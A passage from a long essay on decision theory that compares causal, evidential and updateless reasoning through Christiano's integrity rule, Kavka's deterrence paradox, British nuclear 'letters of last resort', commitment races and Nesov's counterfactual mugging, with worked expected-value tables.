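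Christiano called the rule an approximation and falls back on UDT in some cases. For example, if two people win a prize by thinking of the same number between 1 and 20, he doesn't assume that his choosing 17 makes the other person know he would choose it. Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, found a more troubling problem with the rule's use of "everyone". Someone hiding Anne Frank's family would have to count the disappointment their Nazi neighbours would feel if they knew. Christiano had replied that the neighbours need only learn that he would act subversively if he disagreed with them deeply enough. Hoffman answered that under such a regime it is dangerous to let people believe even that. UDT handles the case better than the rule does because it doesn't require imagining that the neighbours know anything. It counts their suspicions only as far as these actually depend on the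 policy, and then only as a danger to the people in the attic.

### What Alice's trust rests on

Bob's choice can't reach back to the moment when Alice decided to confide in him, and Christiano did not suppose that it could. He argued that pretending otherwise gives roughly the right answer because of how people form expectations of one another. They draw on their past dealings with a person and with similar people, on reputation, on abstract reasoning about what the person might do, and on signs of character in speech and body language. Christiano held that the influence of all these factors must add up to 100%, and that basically all of them give reasons to act with integrity. He noted that some of the reasons apply only because he uses UDT, without marking which. They divide roughly like this:

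| What Alice relies on | Reasons that CDT counts | Reasons that only UDT counts |
|---|---|---|
| Her dealings with Bob | If she finds out, she will trust him less | None |
| Her dealings with similar people | If she finds out, she will trust them less too, and Bob may care about them | People like Bob tend to choose as he does, and he wants them to keep his secrets |
| Bob's reputation | If she finds out, she may tell others | None |
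| Reasoning about what Bob would do | None | Her conclusion depends logically on his decision procedure |
| Her reading of his character | His habits will show when people read him in future | Her earlier reading already reflected what he would do |

The claim about 100% is weaker than it looks because it concerns where Alice's expectations came from, whereas UDT's recommendation depends on how they would have differed if Bob had a different policy. Suppose she trusts him because he has kept ten secrets that she would have noticed if he had leaked. A Bob who talks only when he is sure he won't be caught would have kept those ten too. Her experience of him would have been the same, so this part of her trust gives the updateless Bob no reason to keep the eleventh.

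Perhaps few people are such careful opportunists. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a review of experiments, reports that a person's behaviour in one cooperative game helps predict their behaviour in others, and that people strongly prefer partners who have cooperated before. If Bob is consistent in this way, Alice can learn something from his record about how he behaves when no one is watching.

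Reading character looks less reliable, at least among strangers. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students who didn't know each other talked in groups of three, then played surprise one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and guessed who had cooperated. They did no better than chance. Among people who watched the conversations on video, only those who had not heard about the game came close to beating chance. Alice may read Bob better because she has known him for longer than one conversation, but q could still be uncomfortably close to p.

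The channel that depends on other people's reasoning matters most in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a 2011 LessWrong post. It discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy traveller for his organs, without anyone suspecting her. According to the post, a surgeon who is confident of secrecy should kill him under CDT, but not under UDT or timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. If a theory recommended such killings, other people could deduce this and would avoid any hospital where surgeons followed it. But this argument works only if patients know which theory their surgeon follows and can work out what it recommends. If they would have come to the hospital regardless, the argument gives her no reason to spare the traveller.

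A commenter there described the real case of a gay social worker who worked with gay men in a small community and sometimes saw friends go home with clients he knew to be HIV positive. He said nothing, because people who thought professionals broke confidentiality, even to save lives, would stop getting tested. Under CDT, that harm counts in proportion to the chance that a warning would become known. Under UDT, he can have a further reason to keep the confidence even if a warning would stay secret, provided that clients' trust depends on what social workers actually do and other social workers decide the same way he does.

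### When the chance of discovery shrinks

Much of Christiano's case for integrity would persuade a causal agent too. He imagines that Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting Bob's bad behaviour. If she reacted equally strongly in both cases, the lower chance would cut Bob's expected penalty by 90%. But if her reaction is ten times as strong when the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is unchanged, since 0.5 × 10 and 0.05 × 100 both equal 5.

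Christiano gave three reasons to expect a stronger reaction. If Alice wants to discourage bad behaviour, she needs a bigger penalty when she can rarely impose it. She also has about a tenth as much evidence about how people act when discovery is that unlikely, so each piece counts for nearly ten times as much. And people are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they probably won't get caught, because they see this as better evidence of real character.

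The first reason is a standard result in the economics of law. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that when the probability of detection is fixed at p, the best fine for a harm h is h/p, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. They trace the essential idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Once h/p exceeds what the offender can pay, the fine stays at that maximum, and the expected fine falls with the probability of detection. Mistaken blame also weakens deterrence. If Alice sometimes blames a friend who kept her secret, keeping it protects Bob less.

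Friends cannot impose unlimited penalties either. Suppose the worst Alice can do is end the friendship and warn everyone they both know, and that this would be a loss of 300 for Bob. The table gives his expected loss from sharing the secret under three assumptions about her reaction.

| Chance of discovery | Reaction grows in full proportion | Reaction grows, up to 300 | Reaction is always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
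| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If g is 2, the causal Bob keeps the secret whenever the figure is above 2. If Alice's reaction has a ceiling of 300, he keeps it when the chance of discovery is 1% but shares it when the chance is 0.1%. So the argument can apply to secrets that would probably stay hidden and still fail for those that almost certainly would.

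The second reason has a similar limit. Suppose Bob has had 100 chances to cheat Alice unnoticed. If she could check half of them, a betrayal she discovers is one of 50 observations. If she could check 5%, it is one of five. The expected damage to her opinion of him, after multiplying by the chance of discovery, is the same in both cases. But if her first impression of Bob counts for as much as two observations, the expected damage is proportional to d / (100d + 2), where d is the chance of discovery. At 5%, it is about three quarters of what it was at 50%, and at 0.1% it is about a twentieth of what it was at 50%. The reasoning also requires Alice to sort her experiences by how easily she could have missed a betrayal. If she lumps them all together, discovering a hidden betrayal damages her opinion of Bob no more than an open one would.

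Evidence on punishment suggests that people don't react more strongly to wrongs that are hard to detect. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, gave 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix three personal injury cases in which a company already owed $200,000 in compensation. They varied how often companies had to pay in situations of that kind, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100. The deterrence formula calls for punitive damages of $800,000 at the higher rate and $19.8 million at the lower one. The average awards were about $1.01 million and $0.89 million, a small difference in the wrong direction that was not statistically significant. In a second study, 75% of 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where deterrence theory is part of the first-year course, rejected a plan to raise tax penalties in a state with fewer tax inspectors. *Why Do We Punish?*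 (2002) likewise found that people were sensitive to how serious an offence was but not to how likely it was to be detected.

These results count against Christiano's first reason, since hardly anyone seems to set penalties that way. They are weaker evidence against the other two, because a juror punishing a stranger's company is not deciding whether to trust it with a secret, and because Schkade and colleagues did not test whether stealth increases outrage, though they allowed that it might. One of Christiano's commenters doubted the whole approach, arguing that people can rarely tell what chance of discovery a wrongdoer expected.

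### The case where nobody will ever know

Christiano also considered an extreme case, in which no one will ever learn what he did, and the people affected know nothing about him and have never dealt with him or anyone like him. He asked whether he should then "go back to being a consequentialist jerk". He argued that the answer tells us little about ordinary life, and did not argue that he should behave well in the extreme case. He thinks the downside of bad behaviour rises steeply when the chance of discovery is just above zero and then levels off, so behaving badly when discovery is impossible does not imply behaving even somewhat badly when it is very unlikely.

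The first column of figures in the table shows the most extreme form of this shape, jumping from 0 to 5 as soon as discovery is possible. With a ceiling on Alice's reaction, the steep part covers every chance of discovery below about 1.7%, which includes many well-kept secrets. Christiano had another argument that doesn't depend on her reaction. A case is truly extreme only if nobody can observe the act, nobody could have read the agent beforehand, and nobody knows anything about how the agent decides. Bob's case is not that extreme, because Alice already knew him when she confided in him.

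If a talkative stranger on a train tells his secret to whoever sits next to him, p and q are both 1. If he gets off without learning the listener's name, discovery is practically impossible. The listener may still care about his wishes, and both theories take that into account. If the listener doesn't care about them and passing the secret on would do some good, CDT and UDT both recommend passing it on.

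### One policy for many secrets

After making these arguments, Christiano said he usually doesn't think about them and simply tries to act with integrity. Following a single policy takes less computation and mental effort than working out exactly when it is safe to cheat. Suppose Bob shares only the secrets that seem perfectly safe to share, gaining 2 each time he is right and losing 98 each time he is wrong. This beats always keeping quiet only if he is wrong less than one time in 50. Someone who wants to talk may well overestimate their accuracy by more than two percentage points.

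This advantage of a simple policy does not depend on which theory Bob follows. He observes only that a secret seems safe to tell. A causal Bob who knows how often he misjudges this should assume that telling an apparently safe secret carries that much risk, and he will keep the secret. An updateless Bob will keep it too, since only the effects of the act matter here. UDT adds a further benefit if Alice can predict a simple policy more easily, since that would widen the gap between p and q.

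Other people's reactions are also a reason not to calculate. Across five experiments, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* found that observers place more trust in people who help without weighing what they will lose by it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* uses a mathematical model to show how observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty may demand sacrifices as evidence of it, even from people who claim a legitimate excuse. So even though Bob has a good reason for talking, Alice might still hold it against him if she found out. CDT counts all these effects, but they occur only if somebody sees how Bob behaves.

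In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) describes a value that Bob would destroy by calculating, even if nobody saw him do it. Friends give each other fidelity as well as particular favours, and fidelity means staying loyal across a wide range of circumstances, including inconvenient ones. If Bob keeps the secret only because his calculation favoured it this time, Alice does not have his fidelity, even if she thinks she does. Pettit treats fidelity as a real consequence of how someone acts, so an agent who values it has a reason to be loyal unseen. CDT can account for this reason by including the value of fidelity in the agent's utilities, as it did for a survivor who valued keeping promises for its own sake.

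A simple policy need not be absolute. Christiano weighs keeping his word alongside other pros and cons, and he observes that the people he knows who take promises most seriously rarely make them. He also has an altruistic reason for not lowering his integrity to the level that suits him best. If perfect integrity is best for everyone collectively and slightly less is best for him, he is happy to give up the small personal benefit.

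### Whether consequentialism already covers all this

One commenter thought Christiano's essay was confused, because an ideal utilitarian already considers how breaking a confidence would affect other people's opinions and later behaviour, and so doesn't need a separate idea of integrity. The commenter granted that people with limited minds need rules of thumb, but said Christiano had not shown that his was the best one. The commenter also argued that people earn trust by following their society's existing standards, and that someone who qualified "I'll be there for you whatever happens" with a cost-benefit threshold would only seem strange.

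Christiano replied that the promise is straightforward if the speaker means what listeners will take it to mean. He answered the main objection by arguing that the commenter's view is self-defeating, because an ideal utilitarian of this kind should not persuade others to become one, and should stop being one as soon as possible, for the reason Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates. The commenter still disagreed, arguing that if believing in utilitarianism has bad effects, utilitarians should want fewer people to believe it, but that this doesn't affect which acts are best.

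The commenter is right about the causal channels, and the detection argument is itself ordinary consequentialism. But the commenter leaves out the trust that Alice has already given because she correctly predicted Bob's conduct. Whether that trust should count is part of the old disagreement about whether to assess policies or acts. Another commenter complained, with some justification, that the essay's case for honesty did nothing to support the rule the essay began with. A reaction that grows as detection becomes less likely is a reason to keep secrets, but not to pretend that everyone already knows them.

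About six years later, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed the essay. He no longer thought consequences were the only standard for judging such a principle, and he suspected that his attempts to derive other moral intuitions from consequentialism had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. He had also become less willing to retaliate. But he found a range of consequentialist arguments for common-sense morality more convincing than before, partly because he had become more sympathetic to cooperating with distant agents who reason alike. He was less sure about the whole subject but still considered integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

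Critch (2017), in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, focuses on trust that someone has already given. People who have benefited from a friend's trust may feel that staying loyal is a waste. Critch thinks this can be a mistake even when disloyalty wouldn't harm their reputation. A friend who offers an opportunity had some chance of predicting how the other person would use it, much like the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem. According to Critch, this is a mistake because the person deciding cannot rule out being a figure in the friend's imagination, whose choice determines whether the friend makes the offer. Alice's rough impression of Bob hardly seems detailed enough to contain someone making a decision, but the updateless argument only requires p and q to differ.

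The argument can hold even when the prediction is poor. Critch imagines a predictor who is perfect 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. Leaving the $1,000 behind is still the better policy, because a tenth of $1,000,000 is far more than $1,000. Critch adds that the reason for loyalty is stronger the more valuable the opportunity was and the better the friend understood the person. Between friends, the value of being trusted with a secret is seldom a thousand times the gain from sharing it. If Alice sees through Bob 10% of the time and otherwise has a 50% chance of confiding in him, p is 0.55 and q is 0.45. With s at 10, g at 2 and no chance of discovery, keeping her secret is worth 5.5 and sharing it 5.4. With g at 3, sharing is worth 5.85, so the updateless Bob tells his colleague.

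## Retaliating after deterrence has failed

Alice trusted Bob partly because of what she expected him to do unseen, and an enemy can fear a government for the same reason. Each new British prime minister writes to the captains of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if war has cut them off from everyone in command. As prime minister, David Cameron confirmed this in an answer to Parliament but declined to comment further (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Missiles*, 2015). As far as Forces News could tell, the prime minister can use these "letters of last resort" to instruct the captains to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or put their submarines under American or Australian command.

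Forces News also reports that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, destroys the letters unread when a new prime minister takes over. The Ministry of Defence has confirmed that it keeps no old letters, explaining that they are "only retained until replaced by a later version" (Pashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office has information about which orders a prime minister can choose from but will not release it. The Ministry of Defence (2019) also refused to explain how a new letter reaches a submarine already at sea, because the information would interest potential adversaries.

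If deterrence works, nobody except the prime minister ever needs to know what the letter ordered. But deterrence depends on what other people expect. According to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025), potential adversaries know they would lose far more from an attack than they could gain, although the government is deliberately ambiguous about exactly when it would use its weapons. A captain opens the letter only after deterrence has failed, when firing the missiles may achieve nothing except more deaths.

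### Kavka's paradox

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

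Kavka defined a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. Second, this intention would very likely prevent the offence. Third, the threatened harm is smaller than the harm of the offence or about as great. Fourth, carrying out the threat would be wrong if the offence happened. Kavka thought few real cases meet the first condition, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

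Most people would agree that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows to be wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is still at fault if the insult never comes. Kavka argued that deterrent intentions are an exception, and that it can be right to form one even when it would be wrong to carry it out. An intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

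Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good defender could not form this intention. Such a person would see conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and pledging to retaliate would not change those reasons. The defender could hand the decision to a vengeful person or to an automatic system. Kavka suggested that the defender could also begin a process, such as a programme of re-education, that would make their future self vengeful. So it might be right for a good person to try to corrupt themselves.

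Kavka was mainly concerned with morality. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, distinguished Kavka's moral paradox from a parallel one about rationality, in which forming an intention serves the agent's ends but carrying it out does not. He noted that the two paradoxes coincide if the agent's ends are good and the stakes are high enough. CDT gives rise to the paradox about rationality because it recommends forming the intention to retaliate if doing so will deter the enemy, but recommends against retaliating once the attack has happened.

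### Gauthier's solution and the replies to it

The philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements, tried to remove the paradox in a 1984 article. According to MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier argued that forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected results, and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. He concluded that retaliating must be rational too, even though it makes things worse by the agent's own standards.

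As MacIntosh observes, this sounds like a bad argument, because the usefulness of a claim does not make it true. Gauthier's fuller argument was that an agent can deter an enemy who understands how it chooses if it adopts the disposition with the best results and then acts on it, but not if it chooses each act for its own results. Gauthier thought that the acts are rational because the disposition is. On this view, an agent has no reason to reconsider retaliating if deterrence fails, because it allowed for that possibility when it chose the disposition.

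Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's article but denied that retaliating inherits its rightness from the intention to retaliate. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so Lewis could consistently call the first right and the second wrong. He accepted the sad consequence that doing the right thing might cause the wrong one. This is close to Parfit's view of the man who takes the drug. Lewis also thought that someone who forms such an intention both protects the country and stands ready to massacre people for no purpose, and he saw no need to combine these facts into a single verdict on the person.

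According to MacIntosh, Kavka also held that retaliating remains irrational, but thought the defender is less than fully rational whatever they do. A defender who does not form the intention to retaliate acts irrationally by leaving the country open to attack. One who forms it and retaliates does something irrational. One who forms it and then holds back avoids that irrational act, but fails to follow an intention that it was rational to have.

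The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued against Gauthier's theory from its own premises. A disposition to retaliate is best before the enemy attacks, but afterwards it can no longer deter anybody, and the best disposition is to hold back. An agent who always acts on the best disposition should therefore switch. The enemy can foresee this and will not be deterred, so it was not rational to form the intention to retaliate. Gauthier could answer that it is best to be someone who sticks to old dispositions. MacIntosh replies that after the attack it is best to be someone who reconsiders them.

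UDT has an answer to Vorobej that Gauthier lacked. An updateless agent can reconsider as often as it likes and get the same result, because even after an attack its comparison includes the much more likely outcomes in which the enemy did not attack. Defenders of UDT still have to explain why an agent that knows it has been attacked should give weight to those outcomes. Lewis would say that it should not, for the same reason that a causal theorist tells the rescued hitchhiker to keep the $1,000.

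MacIntosh prefers a third solution, in which it is rational for the defender to change what they care about. Someone who came to want retaliation for its own sake could rationally both intend it and carry it out. Lewis had considered a similar move in a footnote, where he granted that a person could implant a desire to retaliate. But he said that acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would not serve the person's desires as a whole. UDT does not require any such change, so a defender who follows it can retaliate while still hating the extra deaths as much as before.

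### Keeping assurances and giving up threats

Some philosophers thought that Gauthier's view of retaliation discredited his whole theory, including the part about keeping agreements. Retaliating seemed monstrous to them, and knowingly doing it at such a cost to one's own aims seemed plainly irrational. In 1994 Gauthier agreed with them about retaliation. MacIntosh describes the revised theory in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. It is rational to form an intention only if the agent expects to be better off carrying it out than if the agent had never formed it, and rational to carry it out only if the agent still expects this when the time comes.

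This test separates assurances from threats. Suppose one person will cooperate first if she can see that another will cooperate in return. The second person loses something by returning the favour, but he still does better than if he had never intended to return it and she had refused to cooperate. Parfit's hitchhiker passes the test too, because a passenger who pays is better off than one left in the desert. An agent who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if he had never made it, because the enemy has attacked anyway and retaliating adds to the damage.

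A commitment can sound like an assurance but have the structure of a threat. MacIntosh gives the example of someone who will cooperate first with a probability of 80%, but only if the other person makes it certain that he will cooperate second. One time in five, the second person will have to cooperate with somebody who has already cheated him. Gauthier accepted that his new theory forbids this commitment. MacIntosh also finds it strange that people who want to reduce the chance of massive harm cannot rationally deter it because they are so averse to harm.

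An agent following UDT treats assurances and threats alike. It weighs the loss from carrying out a policy, multiplied by the probability of having to do so, against the policy's effect on the other person's behaviour. This can make the agent harsher than one following Gauthier's later theory, but also more willing to cooperate, since it may accept the 80% arrangement if the expected gain is large enough.

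### How well the enemy reads the orders

Kavka, Gauthier and Lewis were all considering an enemy who can tell whether the intention is real. The letters of last resort make that much less certain. Suppose an attack costs the country 100, and retaliating costs a further 100 by the prime minister's own values, which include the lives of people in the attacking country. The chance of an attack is 1% if the adversary expects retaliation and 5% if it does not. The adversary guesses the orders correctly with probability q. The expected costs of the two policies are

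retaliate: [0.01q + 0.05(1 − q)] · 200 = 10 − 8q

hold back: [0.05q + 0.01(1 − q)] · 100 = 1 + 4q

Retaliating is the better policy *ex ante* when 10 − 8q is less than 1 + 4q, that is, when q is greater than 0.75.

| Accuracy of the guess (q) | Chance of attack, retaliate | Expected cost, retaliate | Chance of attack, hold back | Expected cost, hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 6 | 3% | 3 |
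| 0.60 | 2.6% | 5.2 | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 2% | 4 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1.4% | 2.8 | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 1% | 2 | 5% | 5 |

If the adversary cannot read the orders, q is 0.5. The chance of an attack is then 3% under either policy, and retaliating doubles the harm from a war, so UDT recommends holding back, as CDT does. If q is 0.6, orders to retaliate make an attack less likely, but not by enough to justify the extra harm. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's prediction needed to be only slightly better than chance because the payment was tiny compared with the value of the passenger's life. Here, retaliating doubles the agent's losses, so the adversary's forecast must be much more accurate for UDT to recommend it.

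The threshold rises with the cost of retaliating. At a cost of 200, q has to exceed 0.875. At 400, the two policies are equally good when the adversary reads the orders perfectly, since a 1% chance of losing 500 is as bad as a 5% chance of losing 100. Above 400, UDT never recommends retaliation in this example, however transparent the prime minister is.

CDT's recommendation to the prime minister depends on how the adversary makes its guess. If the adversary relies on the prime minister's past speeches and known temperament, the letter can't change what it believes, and CDT recommends ordering the captain to hold back. If spies might steal a copy of the letter, the orders affect the chance of an attack, so a causal prime minister might order retaliation for the same reasons as an updateless one. A causal captain who shared the prime minister's values and felt free to disobey would not fire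 once retaliation was pointless, so an adversary would have to predict the captain's choice as well as the letter's contents.

Adversaries probably have little evidence of what a prime minister has written. The Independent reports that Keir Starmer, when asked about the letters during an election campaign, would only call them "a matter of high confidentiality". He had previously said he was willing to use nuclear weapons if necessary, but a prime minister who privately intended not to use them would have good reason to say the same. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, was unusually frank. According to Forces News, he said in a BBC documentary that he would find it very difficult to agree to use a nuclear weapon.

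Destroying the old letters removes another source of evidence. If the National Archives published them, adversaries could learn what British prime ministers tend to write, which might raise q for later prime ministers. Each prime minister would then have a causal reason to consider how their letter would affect a successor's ability to deter.

Suppose an adversary is still 90% sure that the submarine would fire, whatever the letter says. The chance of an attack is then 1.4% under either policy, so ordering retaliation has an expected loss of 2.8 and holding back has an expected loss of 1.4. An updateless prime minister relies on the country's reputation to deter attacks and secretly orders the captain not to fire. Deterrence is working well, but UDT no longer has a reason to retaliate, because secrecy means that the chance of an attack doesn't depend on the letter.

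Secrecy does not always remove UDT's reason to retaliate. An adversary that knows the prime minister follows UDT may work out that a secret letter would order restraint, and so fear retaliation less. Its expectation would then depend on the prime minister's policy even though nobody had read the letter. An updateless prime minister who foresaw this would consider an attack more likely under a policy of restraint than under one of retaliation. If the adversary reasoned accurately enough, UDT would recommend retaliation.

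All these figures assume that retaliation would be useless. Lewis thought it "preposterous" to imagine that anyone could know this during a nuclear war. An American president would not know how much of the country was left or how many weapons the enemy still had. A counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war, or it might provoke a further, avoidable attack. Lewis concluded that launching one could be the best gamble available. He also argued that intending to counterattack only if it was right, and only as far as it was right, would be frightening enough to deter anybody. On his view, real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical, because nobody needs to intend useless revenge.

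Lewis's point matters for both theories. Suppose that a counterattack would do 100 units of harm but had a one in four chance of preventing a further 500. Its expected net benefit would be 25, and CDT and UDT would both recommend it, even if the adversary knew nothing of the orders. A submarine captain cut off from all communication would struggle to estimate those chances, which may be a reason for a prime minister to leave the decision to the captain's judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

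### When both sides are updateless

So far the adversary has had a 1% or 5% chance of attacking, but it might have a policy too. If it made itself indifferent to threats, the chance of an attack would be 5% whatever the prime minister ordered. Retaliating would then have an expected loss of 10 and holding back a loss of 5, so UDT would recommend holding back. An aggressor can therefore benefit from being impossible to deter if the defender takes this into account, which in turn gives the defender a reason to adopt a policy of ignoring such manoeuvres. UDT does not settle which of them should give way.

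Suppose an aggressor demands territory worth 10 and threatens a strike that would leave the target worse off by 50 and the aggressor by 5. If the aggressor knows that the target will never give in, it gains nothing by threatening. If the target knows that the aggressor will strike unless it gets the territory, the target does better to hand it over. Each side would therefore like a fixed policy that the other has to adapt to.

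Let x be the aggressor's prior probability that the target will adapt. A policy of always threatening, and striking if the target refuses, has an expected value of 10x − 5(1 − x) for the aggressor, which is positive when x is more than one third. Let y be the target's prior probability that the aggressor will adapt. Always refusing has an expected loss of 50(1 − y) for the target, and giving in loses it 10, so refusing is better when y is more than 0.8. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.9, the aggressor threatens, the target refuses and the aggressor strikes. Together they lose 55, although each chose the better of its two policies given its prior.

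A causal aggressor would not carry out the strike in a one-off dispute, because once the target has refused, striking would only lower the aggressor's payoff by 5. A target that knew this would refuse, and neither side would lose anything. The updateless aggressor is dangerous because it can carry out a threat that no longer serves any purpose.

An updateless agent could adopt a more flexible policy, such as backing down if it finds that the other side is firmly committed. This would prevent the disaster, but an opponent who foresaw it would have a reason to commit. An agent may even do better by committing before it learns what its opponent has decided. If both agents reason this way, they are in a commitment race, in which each settles its policy before thinking properly about the other. They might escape by agreeing on a fair division and refusing to reward anyone who demands more, but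 they would need similar ideas of fairness and enough confidence to consider each other's position before committing.

Christiano's rule was to act as though everyone knew what kind of person he was, which in effect sets q to 1. Applied literally to the example of the letters, the rule would recommend retaliation, with an expected loss of 2 instead of 5. Christiano rejected that kind of reasoning in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He wrote that he would not bomb Moscow in response to an invasion of Latvia just because he assumed that being arbitrarily vindictive would guarantee that nobody invaded. For such cases he relied on UDT instead.

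In 2016 he was hesitant about revenge, but was willing to harm someone who had wronged him believing they would suffer no consequences, even if he gained nothing directly from it. He was keen to do so only if the behaviour had also caused a net loss across everyone involved. About six years later, he was mostly unwilling to retaliate unless people had opted in, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. Someone who has put down a deposit knows the penalty and has accepted it in advance, so the threat is likely to influence their behaviour and neither side has to race to commit first.

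## Paying because a coin could have landed the other way

A captain who fires after deterrence has failed does so for the sake of outcomes that did not happen, in which fear of retaliation kept the peace. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents the same pattern with money at stake. Omega, a stock character in this literature, predicts choices correctly and never lies. It tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails.

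Nesov ruled out the usual reasons for paying. Handing over the money changes nothing else in the world, and Omega will never return. The agent had not heard of the game before Omega described it, so it could not have committed to paying in advance. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics posits, so there are not many other versions of the agent collecting $10,000.

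The argument for paying doesn't depend on Omega being there to take the money. Suppose a letter asks the agent to burn $100 alone at home, and nobody ever checks. The payoffs stay the same, because the payment after heads depended only on a prediction of what the agent would do. Unlike the rescued hitchhiker, who is alive because he is someone who pays, an agent who burns the money has gained nothing from being disposed to pay and knows that it never will. Before the toss, though, paying looks like an excellent policy, because it loses $100 half the time and wins $10,000 half the time, for an average gain of $4,950.

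### Dai's program for the case

Dai used this as the first worked example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, writing out the world as a short program. Dai swapped the faces of the coin, so in the program Omega asks for money after heads. It runs like this:

1. The program takes the result of the toss as its input and sets the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the result is heads, the program runs the agent's decision algorithm, S, on the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts 100 from the balance.
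3. If the result is tails, the program runs Omega's prediction routine on S, again with the input "heads". If the routine returns "give $100", the program adds 10,000 to the balance.

The program never calls S directly after tails, but S's answer to "heads" still affects the outcome there because the prediction routine computes that answer. S therefore counts both branches, each at its prior weight of one half. Giving leaves the agent with 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050. Refusing leaves it with 100 either way.

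Dai did not fix the accuracy of the prediction routine. Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, and measure each policy by its average gain over the starting balance:

pay: ½ · 10,000q − ½ · 100 = 5,000q − 50

refuse: ½ · 10,000(1 − q) = 5,000 − 5,000q

Paying is the better policy *ex ante* when q is greater than 0.505.

| Accuracy of the prediction (q) | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
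|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 0.505 | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| 0.60 | 2,950 | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,450 | 500 |
| 1.00 | 4,950 | 0 |

Like the driver in the desert, Omega needs to predict only slightly better than chance, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. The figures use Dai's assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. If utility were the logarithm of the balance, an agent with only $100 would refuse under UDT too, because paying would mean an even chance of ending up with nothing, which has infinitely negative utility. An agent with $200 would pay if Omega were a perfect predictor.

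The reasoning that leads an updateless agent to pay Omega could also lead it to do harm, so its willingness to pay is not a kind of generosity. One of Nesov's commenters changed the stakes so that after heads Omega would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence, and after tails it asks the agent to murder 15 people. Another commenter, responding to the ever larger stakes, said that anyone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone mad. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it is only a reason to doubt that the story could be true. An updateless agent certain of the story would weigh the 15 deaths against the prize just as it weighs the $100, and might commit the murders, while a causal agent that cared at all about the victims would not.

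### The same question at three different times

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay once the agent has seen the coin, although both would have recommended committing to pay if the question had come early enough.

| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its prediction | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the prediction, before seeing the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
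| After seeing the coin | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Before Omega makes its prediction, committing to pay helps cause Omega to predict payment. Nesov suggested committing by signing a contract with a third party, under which the agent loses $1,000 if it keeps the $100. Once Omega has made its prediction, a causal agent sees committing as only an even chance of losing $100. An evidential agent still commits, because committing is evidence that Omega has predicted payment. After learning that they have lost the toss, both agents assign zero probability to having won, so neither sees any benefit to offset the $100 loss.

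Another commenter offered a more everyday version. A travelling lottery sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and when it reaches your house, only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. People in the discussion tended to agree that you owe it to him. But you have a long friendship with Bob and would like him to do the same again, and CDT also counts these as reasons to pay. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld a winning ticket if he thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing one. The intuition that you should pay Bob is therefore weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

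### Reasons to pay without having promised

UDT recommends what the agent would have committed itself to, and the obvious objection is that the agent made no such commitment. Defenders of UDT can reply that the hitchhiker was in effect committed all along, because the driver was predicting what he would do. In Nesov's case, being someone who pays would have benefited the person the agent would have been if the coin had landed heads.

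*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) discusses what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to act updatelessly, given that doing so looks bad from their current perspective. It describes several reasons to adopt UDT, some of which hold up against this objection much better than others.

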